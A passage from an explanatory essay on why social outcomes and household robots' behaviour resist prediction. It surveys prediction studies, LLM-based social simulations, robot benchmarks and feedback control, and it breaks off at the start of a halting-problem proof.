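where x stands for everything the data contain about a person. For example, suppose that half of the children with the same x end up with a grade of 2 and half with a grade of 4. The best prediction is 3, which is always off by 1, so the irreducible error is 1. If a model predicts 3.3 instead, its learning error is 0.3² = 0.09, and its average squared error is 1.09.

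The error is irreducible only for the given data. If somebody found a survey question that distinguished the two halves, the irreducible error would fall from 1 to 0.

Lundberg and colleagues chose many children because their grades were far from the prediction of the Challenge's best model. In some cases, the apparent reason arose only after the survey had collected its last predictors, when the children were nine. Bella had a happy childhood and two employed parents, but her father died unexpectedly, her mother became depressed, and Bella began to struggle at school. Charles attended an online school, usually from the dining room under his parents' supervision. During the one term used to test the prediction, he worked in the basement, where he often played video games, and his grade average was 1.75 instead of the predicted 3.15. His mother then banned him from working in the basement,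 and his grades recovered.

In other cases, there was a reason for the error, but the survey had not recorded it. Lola's average was 3.75 instead of the predicted 3.04, perhaps because an elderly neighbour had got her ready for school every morning during a difficult period at home. Hennessey's was 1.25 instead of 2.71. At age nine she had said she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest of four options. Many children with a merely distant mother would have ticked the same box, but Hennessey's mother ignored her, fought with her and sometimes threw her out of the house.

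These stories are suggestive, but we shouldn't put much weight on any one of them, because an interviewer with a whole life to search can usually find something that seems to explain a surprising grade. It is more informative that the researchers found no short list of extra questions that would have greatly improved the predictions. The missing information seems to have been different in each family.

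Learning error was probably large too. Even if each of the 12,942 variables had only two possible values, there would be 2¹²⁹⁴² combinations, a number with 3,896 digits. Hardly any child has an exact match in the data, so a model has to estimate how the variables combine. If an expert cut the list to 1,000 variables and allowed only pairs of them to interact, the model would still have to estimate 500,500 numbers from 2,121 training families.

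More data might therefore not help much. Adding more families would reduce learning error but leave irreducible error unchanged. Asking each family more questions would reduce irreducible error but could increase learning error, because the model would have to learn more combinations of answers from the same number of families.

### Hundreds of outcomes instead of six

The Challenge covered only six outcomes, and these might have been unusually hard to predict. Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues therefore predicted 484 outcomes at age 15 from the same survey, training up to 15,160 models for each (*Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds...*, 2026). The median R² was 0.03, and for 31 per cent of the outcomes the selected model was no better than predicting the average.

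Some outcomes were much easier to predict. R² was 0.63 for whether the main carer was married to the child's other biological parent, 0.62 for the child's height and 0.53 for household income. The median R² was 0.11 for outcomes that concerned only a parent and 0.02 for those that concerned only the teenager. This may be because adults' lives are steadier, but the study cannot establish that.

Cantrell and colleagues also measured what meteorologists call skill, the improvement over a simple rule such as "tomorrow will be like today". Their simple rule was a model that used only the variable most closely related to the outcome. The median gain in R² from using the complex procedure was 0.01. Even among the most predictable tenth of outcomes, it was only 0.06.

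The gain was larger for height, at 0.29, but the simple model for height used only the child's sex. When the researchers added how tall the child was for their age at nine, the simple model also reached an R² of 0.62.

Shorter forecasts might be more accurate, since a parent can die or a family can move within six years. Better methods or a larger sample might also help, as the study used standard machine-learning methods and only 2,121 families. However, the task was easier than real forecasting in one respect, because the training and test families came from the same cohort and there was no distribution shift between generations.

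### Who will have a child?

Researchers could test prediction on far more people in the Netherlands, because its government keeps linked records on the whole population. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest there. Using information up to 2020, 147 researchers tried to predict which residents aged 18 to 45 would have or adopt a child between 2021 and 2023. They first worked with a survey that included 1,382 people with known outcomes. A smaller group then also used government registers covering the families, jobs, taxes, education and housing of about six million people.

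Only 15 per cent of the people in the registers had a child in those years, so a model that always predicted "no child" would be right 85 per cent of the time without identifying anyone who had one. The organisers therefore used a score called F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of the model's "child" predictions that were correct, and recall is the share of people who had a child that the model identified.

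F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The best survey model had a precision of 91 per cent and a recall of 66 per cent, for an F1 of 0.76. The best register model had a precision of 55 per cent and a recall of 64 per cent, for an F1 of 0.59. Out of every 1,000 residents, the register model would predict that about 175 would have a child. About 96 of them would, and the model would miss another 54 residents who had one.

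| Method | F1, survey | F1, registers |
|---|---|---|
| Pick everybody | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| A few basic facts, such as age and partnership | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Stated intention to have children | 0.64 | no such data |
| Language model | not used | 0.57 |
| Transformer trained on life events | not used | 0.57 |
| Best model, using decision trees | 0.76 | 0.59 |

Sivak and colleagues point out that the best models scored three times as high as a basic model that used only a few facts about each person. This comparison slightly overstates the best models' advantage, because the basic model predicted a child only for people with an estimated chance of at least 50 per cent, while several teams tuned their cut-off to maximise F1. The table shows that predicting a child for everybody would have scored higher than the basic model.

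The winning models combined many decision trees, which are short sequences of yes-or-no questions. One competing method gave a language model each person's history as ordinary text. Another trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, on coded sequences of life events.

Language models have become much more capable since the contest in 2024, but the information in the registers probably limited accuracy more than the choice of model did. Very different methods reached similar scores, combining them did not help, and the five best register models all missed the same 21 per cent of the people who had a child. Training on more than about 100,000 people brought little improvement, so the number of people was not the main limit either.

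The best survey model was trained on fewer than 1,000 people with known outcomes, yet it scored higher than a register model trained on about four million. The scores are not directly comparable, because F1 tends to be higher when more people have a child, and 22 per cent of the survey group did. After Sivak and colleagues adjusted the survey data to match the registers, the survey model still scored 0.63. Much of its advantage came from people's answers about whether and when they intended to have children, which tax records do not include.

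### The highest score anyone could expect

Even a forecaster who knew a couple's plans perfectly would make mistakes, because nobody can tell how long conception will take. Suppose a couple has a 5 per cent chance of conceiving each month. To have a baby within three years, they must conceive in roughly the first 27 months, which has a probability of 1 − 0.95²⁷, or 75 per cent. The best prediction is that they will have a child by then, but it will be wrong for one such couple in four, even if we ignore miscarriages.

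Sivak and colleagues simulated this kind of chance to estimate a ceiling for F1:

1. They created an artificial population by drawing women at random from the survey and copying their age, partnership status and intentions.
2. They assumed that everybody who had a partner and wanted a child within three years kept trying. The simulation gave each of them a level of fertility at random, based on medical data, and then used chance to decide when they conceived and whether the pregnancy led to a birth.
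3. They assumed that nobody else had a child, except for some partnered people whose contraception failed, whom the simulation also chose at random.
4. They trained a simple model on age, partnership and intentions in one part of this population and tested it on another.

In the artificial population, only those three facts and chance affect who has a child. The model is given all three facts, so its errors come from chance. If failed contraception causes 1 per cent of births, the ceiling is 0.94 for the survey and 0.96 for the registers. If it causes 17 per cent, the estimated share of Dutch births that are unplanned, the ceilings are 0.86 and 0.88.

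The best real scores were well below these ceilings, so the simulated chance in conception and pregnancy cannot account for all the errors. Better data may not remove the rest, because real people also separate, lose jobs and change their minds, which the simulation leaves out. If these events are as hard to foresee as the death of Bella's father, the true ceiling is lower, and may not be far above what the teams achieved. But the ceiling could also be higher, because differences in fertility that the simulation treats as chance may partly depend on genes or health, which doctors could measure. Sivak and colleagues think that on balance they have probably underestimated the role of chance.

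Yan and Rahal (2024) argue in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* that prediction errors show how hard an outcome is to predict from particular information, but not how random it is. To measure its randomness, researchers would first have to remove every error due to missing data, poor measurement or an imperfect model, and they could never be sure that they had finished. Yan and Rahal criticise Lundberg and colleagues for calling life outcomes difficult to predict without adding that the difficulty depends on the information used. The disagreement is mostly about wording, since Lundberg and colleagues define irreducible error relative to the available data.

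Yan and Rahal hope that new kinds of data will make lives much more predictable. But if, as they argue, nobody can locate the limit of predictability, then nobody can promise that predictions can still improve much. Anyone making a decision this year will have to accept the errors that remain when using the information available now.

### Songs and tweets

Researchers can separate chance from ignorance more directly if they can run the same events several times. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) did this with pop music in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, usually known as the Music Lab experiment. They let 14,341 visitors to a website listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw only the names of the bands and songs. The website randomly assigned the others to eight separate "worlds", where they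 also saw how many earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song. Every world started with the same songs and no downloads.

The experimenters measured a song's quality by its popularity among visitors who could not see other people's choices. The best songs rarely did badly in any world, and the worst rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the others. When the experimenters strengthened the social influence by listing the songs in order of popularity, the songs' popularity differed more between worlds. Nobody could have predicted these differences from facts about the songs or the population of visitors, because those were the same in all eight worlds.

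In every world with visible download counts, however, popularity was more unequal than among visitors who chose independently. A forecaster could therefore have predicted bigger hits, but not which songs they would be.

*Leading the Herd Astray* describes a similar experiment, with 12,207 participants, in which the researchers made the least popular songs appear the most popular, and vice versa. For most songs the false popularity became real over time, much as the rumour came true in Merton's story of the bank.

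*Exploring Limits to Prediction in Complex Social Systems* (Martin, Hofman and colleagues, 2016) tested how well models could predict the number of times a Twitter post would be shared. The study covered 852 million posts with links to popular websites, and the models used only information available before each post appeared. The best model explained slightly less than half of the variance (R² = 0.48). A model that used only the average number of shares of the user's earlier posts did almost as well, while one that used only facts about the content explained less than 5% of the variance.

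The researchers simulated posts spreading through a network of seven million users to find out how much better a forecaster could do. If all posts were equally infectious, a forecaster who knew exactly who had started each post and how infectious it was could reach an R² of 0.93. If infectiousness varied by 15 per cent around its average, the limit fell to 0.60, even though the forecaster still knew how infectious each post was. This is because more infectious posts can spread much further, and how far they get depends on chance. These figures come from a simplified network and may not hold for Twitter, but they show that a forecaster can know all the relevant causes and still often be wrong.

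The accuracy that a study reports depends on exactly what the researchers predicted and how they measured success. In *Prediction and explanation in social systems*, Hofman, Sharma and Watts (2017) reanalysed the Twitter data with a single model. Depending on how they scored it and which posts they included, they could have called its predictions "extremely accurate" or reported that 60 per cent of the variance remained unexplained. Predictions also improve greatly if the forecaster can first watch a post spread for a while, just as a film's total revenue is much easier to predict after its opening weekend. Such predictions help to spot a success early, but they do not show that anyone could have predicted it before the post or film came out.

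### Simulated societies

Another approach is to simulate a society with an agent-based model, in which many individuals follow rules and affect one another. The economist Thomas Schelling published a famous example in 1971, in which each household moves if too few of its neighbours belong to its own group. Even if every household would be content in a mixed area, the groups can end up in almost separate districts. The model shows how segregation can arise without strong prejudice, but it cannot predict which family will live on which street, and other rules might produce the same pattern.

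Researchers have used simulations for both explanation and forecasting from the start. *Artificially intelligent agents in the social and behavioral sciences* (Holme and Tsvetkova, 2025) quotes the AI pioneer Edward Feigenbaum, who argued in 1963 that simulation forces theorists to be complete, because the program won't run if they leave out a necessary mechanism. In the same era, the political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool and his colleagues simulated international crises and American presidential elections to help people make decisions. Forecasting is a harder test than explanation, because a model must correctly predict events before they happen rather than just show that its rules can produce a known pattern.

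One obstacle to forecasting is that small differences between people can decide what a crowd does. In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter illustrated this with an imaginary crowd of 100 people in a square. Each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins in. The first person's threshold is 0, the second's is 1, and so on up to 99. The first person starts, the second follows, and eventually all 100 riot. But if the second person's threshold were 2 instead of 1, the first person would riot alone, even though the average threshold would have risen only from 49.5 to 49.51. If all 100 people had the average threshold, nobody would riot.

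Lack of variety is a problem for a newer kind of simulation, in which language models play the people. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 21 such studies. Most compared their results with real data, but fewer than half checked whether the simulated people differed from one another as much as real people do. Most of those that checked found too little variety. In a number-choosing game, for example, the language model GPT-4 favoured the same popular numbers as human players but chose the less popular ones much less often than they did. Wu and colleagues call this behaviour an "average persona". Simulations with this flaw may reproduce the average answer in an opinion poll but still predict riots very badly.

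Tests against past events can also be misleading, because the language model's training data may have included the outcome. Wu and colleagues warn that removing names and dates from the instructions does not reliably help, since the model may still recognise the situation. The evidence they review shows only limited success in predicting social dynamics when models have only the information a real forecaster would have. Newer models may produce more varied behaviour, but researchers will need to test them on events that happen after their training to show that they can forecast.

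Some users of these simulations do not claim to forecast. In *LLM-Agent-based Social Simulation for Attitude Diffusion*, Reji (2026) used 100 language-model agents to simulate 15 days of online debate after an anti-immigration march in Dublin. The agents received a timeline of developments after the march, so the simulation could not have forecast them. Reji presents it as a way to test theories and calls validation the central challenge for the field.

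### Why totals are often easier to predict

Some forecasts about societies are accurate enough for institutions to rely on. Life insurers use mortality tables, which give the share of people of each age who are likely to die within a year. Governments use population forecasts to plan schools and pensions. Individuals can also be predictable when they have strong habits. Hofman and colleagues cite a study of 50,000 mobile phone users, who in any given hour were at their most-visited location 70 per cent of the time.

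A country's total population is easy to forecast over short periods because most of next year's residents already live there. Suppose a country has 10 million people, 100,000 births and 90,000 deaths a year, and no migration. If a forecaster predicts 10 per cent too many births and 10 per cent too few deaths, the forecast for next year's population is too high by 19,000 people, or 0.19 per cent. Over several decades the errors add up, and errors in the number of births lead to further errors when those children reach the age to become parents.

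Short-range epidemic forecasts benefit from similar inertia, since many of next week's patients have already caught the disease. If there are 1,000 new cases this week and the weekly number grows by between 10 and 30 per cent a week, there will be between 1,100 and 1,300 new cases next week, but in ten weeks the weekly number could be anywhere from about 2,600 to 13,800. Martin and colleagues distinguish between predicting a city's flu cases a few days ahead and predicting the next flu pandemic months ahead, and success at the first is weak evidence of success at the second.

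Averaging also makes totals easier to predict, as with the dice and house fires. Suppose half of a city's families have a 2 per cent chance of eviction next year, the other half have a 10 per cent chance, and a forecaster knows which half each family is in. Her R² for individual families would be less than 0.03, because even in the riskier half nine families in ten will keep their homes. But if each half contains 10,000 families and the evictions are independent, she can be 95 per cent confident of 173 to 227 evictions in the safer half and 941 to 1,059 in the riskier one.

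A model that estimates each person's risk exactly can therefore still have an R² of 0.03. The models in Cantrell and colleagues' study may not have been that accurate, but a low score for individuals is weak evidence about how well a model estimates rates.

The same contrast appears in real data. Martin and colleagues cite an earlier Twitter model with an R² of only 0.34 for individual posts, but its predicted and actual numbers of shares matched closely on average, with an R² of about 0.98. Averaging had a smaller effect in Cantrell and colleagues' survey, where the median R² was 0.06 for scales that combined several questions, such as an 11-item measure of hardship, and 0.02 for other outcomes.

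Averaging works much less well when people influence one another. In the Music Lab experiment, a song's total downloads were also the sum of many people's choices, but the total varied widely between worlds because later visitors followed earlier ones.

It also works less well when the same event affects everybody, like the flood in the insurance example. If the outcomes of any two people have a correlation of ρ, and each person's outcome has variance σ², the variance of the average over n people is

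σ² [1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n

Without correlation, the variance of the average is σ²/n, which shrinks towards zero as n grows, but with a positive correlation ρ it never falls below ρσ². If ρ is just 0.01, an average over 10,000 people varies as much as an average over 99 independent people. The forecaster's range for the riskier half of the city would then widen from 941–1,059 evictions to roughly 400–1,600.

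A recession could easily cause a correlation of that size. A forecaster cannot detect it from a single year of data, because all the families lived through the same economy that year. Estimating it requires records from many years, including some bad ones, which the operator of a new robot fleet does not have.

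## Why can a robot's behaviour not be predicted completely?

A robot can be hard to predict even in an empty room, although step 3 of the argument attributes its unpredictability to the people around it. The roboticist Erann Gat argued that this difficulty would always remain in *On the Role of Theory in the Control of Autonomous Mobile Robots*, an essay for a 1992 symposium held by AAAI, the American association for AI research.

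### An essay that asked for a refutation

Gat called the essay unscientific and wrote it to start a debate. It concerns "unengineered environments", meaning places that nobody has arranged for the robot's benefit. The argument has two premises:

1. The robots that people have built tend to behave chaotically, so very small differences at the start can lead to large differences later.
2. Unengineered environments contain variations that nobody can model.

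Gat concluded that no formal theory of such robots could have strong predictive power. For example, suppose a robot rolls straight at a chair leg. If a carpet fibre turns it slightly to the left, it ends up in the kitchen, and if the fibre turns it slightly to the right, it ends up in the hall. The argument depends on small differences growing into large ones and on nobody having measured every fibre. Without the first premise, the fibre would not matter, and without the second, an engineer could allow for it.

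The first premise is an observation about the robots of the time, so it might not hold for other robots or tasks. Gat hoped that someone would refute the argument with a theory whose predictions passed controlled experiments.

Part of an answer came from Gat three years later. Gat (1995), in *Towards principled experimental study of autonomous mobile robots*, still found no adequate basis for predicting how robots would behave in unengineered environments, but repeated experiments on real robots and analysed the results statistically. A simulation predicted the real robot's behaviour to a statistically significant degree. The times and distances followed an exponential distribution instead of a bell curve, so the chance that a run lasts longer than t is

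P(T > t) = e^(−t/m)

where m is the average. If the average run takes 5 minutes, half of all runs end within about 3.5 minutes, but 5 per cent take more than 15. Strangely, a run that has already lasted ten minutes will still take another five on average. An onlooker therefore can't tell when the robot will finish, but somebody who plans 100 independent runs can expect them to take between about 400 and 600 minutes in total.

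Nehmzow and Walker (2003) tested the first premise more directly in *Quantitative Description of Robot-Environment Interaction Using Chaos Theory* by measuring how fast small differences grow. They put a small wheeled robot in a square arena and recorded its position four times a second with an overhead camera. One program made the robot follow the wall, and another made it wander like a billiard ball, turning away from obstacles. The differences grew at a rate λ of about 0.1 per second for wall following and 0.3 for wandering.

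If we know the robot's position to within 1 centimetre and can tolerate an error of 50 centimetres, these rates give a prediction horizon of ln(50)/0.1, or about 39 seconds, for wall following and about 13 seconds for wandering. Measuring the position to within 1 millimetre would extend these horizons to only about 62 and 21 seconds.

Nehmzow and Walker then ran the wandering program in two more arenas, one with an obstruction in the centre and one with it off-centre. The growth rate was about 0.3 again. They concluded that the program affects the robot's behaviour much more than the surroundings do, which would be good news, since engineers choose the program. But the three arenas were very similar, and none of them contained a person. The recordings also included camera noise and wheel slip, which can look like chaos. *Deterministic chaos in mobile robots* later applied several more tests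 to robots' recorded positions.

The wandering robot's behaviour was consistent with Gat's first premise. The wall-following robot was much easier to predict because following the wall kept bringing it back on course, so whether the premise holds depends on what the robot is doing.

### One glass, from the table to the dishwasher

Suppose a household robot has to carry a glass from the kitchen table to the dishwasher. Its behaviour can become unpredictable at several points, even if none of its parts fail.

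The robot first has to find the glass, and its sensors are noisy. The MIT roboticist Brooks, in *Challenges for Complete Creature Architectures*, describes two kinds of noise. Some errors change from moment to moment, and averaging 100 independent readings reduces them to about a tenth. Others are consistent but unknown. The compass on one robot gave a different north in different parts of its territory, and the only way to find out what it would read in a given place was to take it, or a similar one, there. Averaging does not reduce such errors, but it was fairly easy to measure how large they could get, and an engineer can design for that range.

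Designing for a range of errors can mean accepting some vagueness. Yap, in the *Proceedings of the 1st Workshop on Robotics Challenges and Vision* (2013), describes route planners that guarantee an answer only in clear cases. With one choice of settings, such a planner would always find a route if one exists with 8 centimetres to spare, and would always report "no path" if none exists with 2 centimetres to spare. If the widest route has between 2 and 8 centimetres to spare, the planner may give either answer. Yap considers this vagueness a good match for robotics, since all sensors and devices have limited accuracy.

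Next, the robot grips the glass. If two fingers each press with force N and the coefficient of friction is μ, they can hold a weight of up to 2μN. A 300-gram glass weighs about 2.9 newtons. If each finger presses with 5 newtons and the dry glass has a μ of 0.4, the fingers can hold 4 newtons. If the glass is wet and μ falls to 0.25, they can hold only 2.5 newtons, and the glass slips. A small difference in wetness can therefore determine whether the robot holds the glass or drops it. Google Research's *The Importance of A/B Testing in Robotics* points out that even in a laboratory, robots get bumped and wear out, the light changes, and the battery's charge affects the force of the motors. Friction is hard to measure before the robot touches the glass, so better measurement helps only a little. Better design, such as adding sensors that detect slipping or switching to plastic tumblers, helps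 more.

The third problem is delay. A robot walking at half a metre per second moves 2.5 centimetres during a 50-millisecond delay, but 1.5 metres during a 3-second delay. Delays are long when a language model issues the commands. *Robot-Use Agents* explains that the model is slow to work out its next command and that internet connections have limited speed. If the delay varies, the robot may respond to the same obstacle in different places on different days. A faster onboard computer would help, as would a simple, fast controller that handles balance and braking while the language model plans.

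At the dishwasher, the robot's camera may capture something that was not in its training data, such as an upside-down colander in the rack. More varied training data would make this rarer. A designer could also make the robot stop when an image looks unfamiliar, if software can reliably recognise such images. But new objects and arrangements can always appear in a kitchen, so some images will always be unfamiliar.

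People make a robot's behaviour hard to predict in a different way, because they react to the robot. The robot could ask for some of the information it lacks about them. Scientific American's *Scientists Are Putting ChatGPT Brains Inside Robot Bodies* gives the example of a dinner-making robot that needs to know whether there is a rice cooker on a high shelf and whether tonight's guest avoids gluten. However, if the robot slows down for a child, a parent may take this as an invitation to reach across it, and the robot then has to react to the parent. As with the child in the street, better sensors cannot reveal the parent's decision in advance. The designers can make the parent's reaction less dangerous by keeping the robot slow and its movements easy to read, and the family can avoid most of the problem by running the robot at night.

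Finally, the robot's behaviour may depend on other machines. Suppose it meets a robot vacuum cleaner in a doorway, and both are programmed to give way. Both wait, possibly for ever, although each is behaving as intended. Brooks treats such interactions as a separate level of study, because groups can show patterns that do not occur with one machine alone. Randomising each machine's timing can make the pair's behaviour more predictable. If each waits a random whole number of seconds from one to ten before moving, they clash only when they draw the same number. This happens in one meeting in ten, and they clash twice in a row in only one in a hundred.

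This depends on design, but no single designer controls every machine in the house. *Explorative Experiments in Autonomous Robotics* gives a more serious example, in which a team of different robots searches a building for victims after a gas leak. The robots communicate, so what one finds can change where the others go. The paper argues that studying such teams in unknown settings requires new kinds of experiment.

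### Rules that nobody wrote

Engineers traditionally program robots with explicit rules, such as "stop if anything is within half a metre". They can read such a rule and work out what the robot will do for a given sensor reading. But a household has too many situations to cover with such rules. Just 30 yes-or-no facts about a kitchen, such as whether the floor is wet, have more than a billion possible combinations. Nautilus' *The Limits of Formal Learning, or Why Robots Can't Dance* (2016) reports that David Chapman, then at MIT, showed mathematically that there could be no feasible, general method for planning for all contingencies.

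A *learned controller* is robot control software trained on data instead of written as explicit rules. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* describes the usual training procedure. A person operates the robot remotely to perform the task hundreds of times, and engineers then train a model on the recordings. The article's interviewee had expected that a robot would need force sensors to insert a key, but the company Physical Intelligence achieved this with only cameras by adding more demonstrations.

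The demonstrations do not settle what the controller will do in new situations. Suppose a trainer demonstrates grip forces of 2, 4 and 6 newtons for glasses weighing 100, 200 and 300 grams. One formula that fits all three examples is

F = w/50

where w is the weight in grams. Another is

F = w/50 + (w − 100)(w − 200)(w − 300)/1,000,000

The added term is zero for each of the three glasses, and the formulas never differ by more than 0.4 newtons between 100 and 300 grams, so a test with ordinary glasses would hardly distinguish them. But for a 600-gram jug, the first formula gives 12 newtons and the second gives 72. A real controller may contain billions of adjustable numbers, so engineers usually can't tell which formula it has learned by reading them.

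Language models have brought a third kind of controller. *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026) traces the boom to RT-2, a model that Google announced in July 2023. To build it, Google took a language model that could also process images and trained it to generate robot actions directly. Other systems use a language model as a planner, which chooses steps such as "open the dishwasher", while other software controls the movements. Early results were often poor. *Evaluation of Habitat Robotics using Large Language Models* (2025) quotes findings from an earlier benchmark, PARTNR, in which the models coordinated badly with partners, lost track of tasks and failed to recover from errors.

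A language model can also write the control program. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.7, working with a robot dog without human help, was about 20 times faster than the fastest human team had been at the same tasks less than a year before. Code from a language model consists of explicit rules that an engineer could read, but when it is written that quickly, it may be that nobody has read it.

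Whether written rules make a robot more predictable depends on what we want to predict. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) compared several ways of controlling a two-armed robot. In a test where the robot had to select the right object, the language model GPT-6 Astra succeeded 90 per cent of the time when it controlled the movements from camera images, while a classical control system succeeded 30 per cent of the time. An engineer could probably explain the classical system's failures more easily, but could have predicted more accurately whether the language model's robot would complete the task.

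### Why the same instruction can lead to different actions

Suppose the family gives the robot the same instruction, "put the glass in the dishwasher", every evening. A language model may respond with different actions for at least three reasons.

First, many systems choose their output partly at random. A language model gives each possible next piece of text, or each possible next movement, a score z. The software turns the scores into probabilities and then draws one option:

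p(i) = e^(z(i)/T) / Σ e^(z(j)/T)

T is a setting called the temperature. If "go left of the chair" has a score of 2, "go right" has a score of 1, and T is 1, the robot goes left 73 per cent of the time and right 27 per cent. If T is 0.5, it goes left 88 per cent of the time, and as T approaches zero it almost always goes left. Engineers can remove this source of variation by making the robot always take the option with the highest score.

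Second, computers round their results, so the order of a calculation can matter. On an ordinary computer, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes out as 0.6000000000000001, but 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes out as 0.6. A shared server may add the same numbers in a different order depending on how many other requests it is handling. The difference rarely matters unless two options have almost equal scores, when it can change which one the robot chooses. Engineers can keep the order the same every time, but this usually makes the calculation slower.

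Third, the robot is given the same words every evening, but the rest of its input differs because the camera image changes with the light, the position of the glass and the robot's own position. Better software cannot remove these differences, and a useful robot has to respond to where the glass is.

### What repeated trials have found

*Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) tested language models on ten tasks, using a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each task, a model practised five times, kept only the notes and code it had written, and then made ten attempts in new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 43.

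Success varied widely between tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart that arrived by conveyor. No model got any laundry into the washing machine, and all the models together put only five dishes in the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts. Somebody who knew the task could therefore often predict the result of a single attempt much better than somebody who knew only the overall figure of 61 per cent.

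A robot can also be incompetent but predictable. Someone who predicted failure on every attempt at the dish task would have been right in 85 of the 90 attempts, or 94 per cent. 机器之心's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, reports a test of the earlier GPT-6 Astra with a real robot arm. In 20 attempts at each task, the arm put a red block into a bowl 19 times but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot only twice. Both results are fairly easy to predict. A task's outcome is hardest to predict when the robot succeeds half the time. However, predicting failure is not enough for safety, because a robot may fail by stopping in front of the dishwasher or by dropping the dish on somebody's foot.

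Since Artificial Analysis changed the scene each time, its results mix the model's own variation with differences between rooms. The robotics company XDOF came closer to pure repetition by having real two-armed robots attempt each of 16 tasks 30 times. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 41.2 per cent of attempts on average, according to the Chinese technology article *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (量子位, 2026). That average could combine a few tasks that nearly always work with others that nearly always fail. To measure variation, it would be more useful to know how often the same robot both succeeded and failed at the same task.

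These success rates are rising quickly. Two months earlier, GPT-6 Astra had scored 19.6 per cent on XDOF's tasks. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks the share of tasks in five robotics benchmarks that the best controller completes at least 80 per cent of the time. That share rose from 17 to 25 per cent in a year, and then to 43 per cent in the three months to November 2026. But on the hardest tasks of one test with real robots, the best language model still finished only one in ten. Much of today's unpredictability in household tasks probably comes from a lack of skill and may soon shrink, though the parts that come from wet glasses and parents' decisions will shrink less.

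Long tasks will remain harder than short ones. If a task has 50 steps and the robot gets each one right 99 per cent of the time, independently of the others, it completes the whole task about 61 per cent of the time (0.99⁵⁰). If it notices and repairs nine out of ten of its mistakes, the figure rises to about 95 per cent (0.999⁵⁰).

### Correcting errors instead of predicting them

That last calculation contains the best reply to Gat's essay. A robot does not need to predict its errors if it can correct them, and engineers call this kind of correction feedback. Suppose the robot's hand should move along a straight line, and something pushes it off course by up to 1 centimetre at each step. If the robot never looks where its hand is, the errors can add up to a metre after 100 steps. Now suppose that at each step it measures the error e and removes a fraction k of it:

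e(n+1) = (1 − k)e(n) + w(n)

Here w is the new push, which is never larger than W. If the hand starts on the line and k is between 0 and 1, the error never exceeds W/k. With k = 0.5 and W = 1 centimetre, the hand always stays within 2 centimetres of the line. The designer needs to know how large the pushes can get, but doesn't need to predict each one.

Brooks argued that robots should rely on such loops instead of on a detailed internal model of the world. The first computer-controlled mechanical hand, built in 1961, already worked this way. Its programmer specified how the sensor readings should change, and the software moved the hand until they did. *On the Role of Stored Internal State* (Gat, 1993) recommends that plans guide the robot while local sensing directly controls its movements, and that the robot be able to detect failures and recover from them.

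Robots controlled by language models use feedback too. 机器之心 describes how GPT-6 Astra drew the Golden Gate Bridge with an arm costing about $150, checking the camera image as it drew. The model chose positions for the hand, and ordinary software calculated the joint angles. The same model was too slow to control a four-legged robot's walking directly, which required 50 commands a second, and the attempt lasted only five seconds. Anthropic likewise found that language models mostly failed when they controlled a robot's joints directly, but could complete real tasks when they supervised an already trained controller.

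Delay can make feedback harmful because the corrections are based on old measurements. If a robot corrects the whole measured error at each step (k = 1) and nothing pushes it, one correction is enough when there is no delay. But if each correction is based on the error one step earlier, then e(n+1) = e(n) − e(n−1). If the first two errors are both 1 centimetre, the next ones are 0, −1, −1, 0, 1 and 1, so the hand swings back and forth forever. With k above 1, the swings would grow.

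Feedback also can't correct an error that the sensors miss. If the camera shows the glass 3 centimetres to the left of its true position, feedback will guide the robot's hand to the wrong place. Some errors can't be reversed, so feedback has to work before the robot lets go of the glass.

Feedback makes the result more predictable, but not the movements that lead to it. To put the glass in the same place every evening, the arm has to move differently each time, depending on where the glass stood and how it slipped. Gat may therefore be right that nobody can predict a robot's exact path through an unengineered environment. That would be enough to support step 3 of the argument, which concerns complete prediction. But the family cares about where the glass ends up and whether the arm hits anyone on the way.

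### Why factory robots repeat themselves

An industrial robot arm can often return to the same position to within a tenth of a millimetre, thousands of times a day. Robots can be almost perfectly predictable in a factory because they are well made and their surroundings are controlled. A clamp holds each part in the same place, the lighting stays the same, and a fence keeps people out.

In a kitchen, the arm would repeat its movements just as precisely, but it would fail to grasp a glass that stood 10 centimetres too far to the left. How predictable the arm is in a production process depends as much on the clamp and the fence as on the arm itself.

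Early mobile robots also relied on controlled surroundings and feedback. Shakey, which the Stanford Research Institute built in the late 1960s, became famous for planning with an internal model of its world. Brooks points out that people had carefully arranged its surroundings so that it could encounter only a few kinds of situation. Its basic actions were also feedback loops, so it could cope when a large block it was pushing slid in an unexpected direction.

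A family can partly do the same by always leaving used glasses on one tray, buying identical tumblers and closing the kitchen door while the robot works. Each measure removes some variation that nobody could otherwise model. The operator of a delivery robot has fewer such options because other people also use the pavement.

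## Can mathematical proof rule out harmful behaviour?

A mathematical proof, like the speed limiter on the delivery robot's motor, can rule out a kind of behaviour without anyone having to predict what the robot will do. Proof also challenges premise 5, that people cannot prevent harmful behaviour they cannot predict. Several writers reply that such proofs are impossible in general, citing a computer science result from the 1930s.

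### Why no procedure can check every program

The result concerns the halting problem, which Landgrebe and Smith compared with the modelling of complex systems. The proof that no program can solve it is short:

1. Suppose somebody has written a checker that reads any program and its input and always answers correctly, either "stops" or "runs forever".
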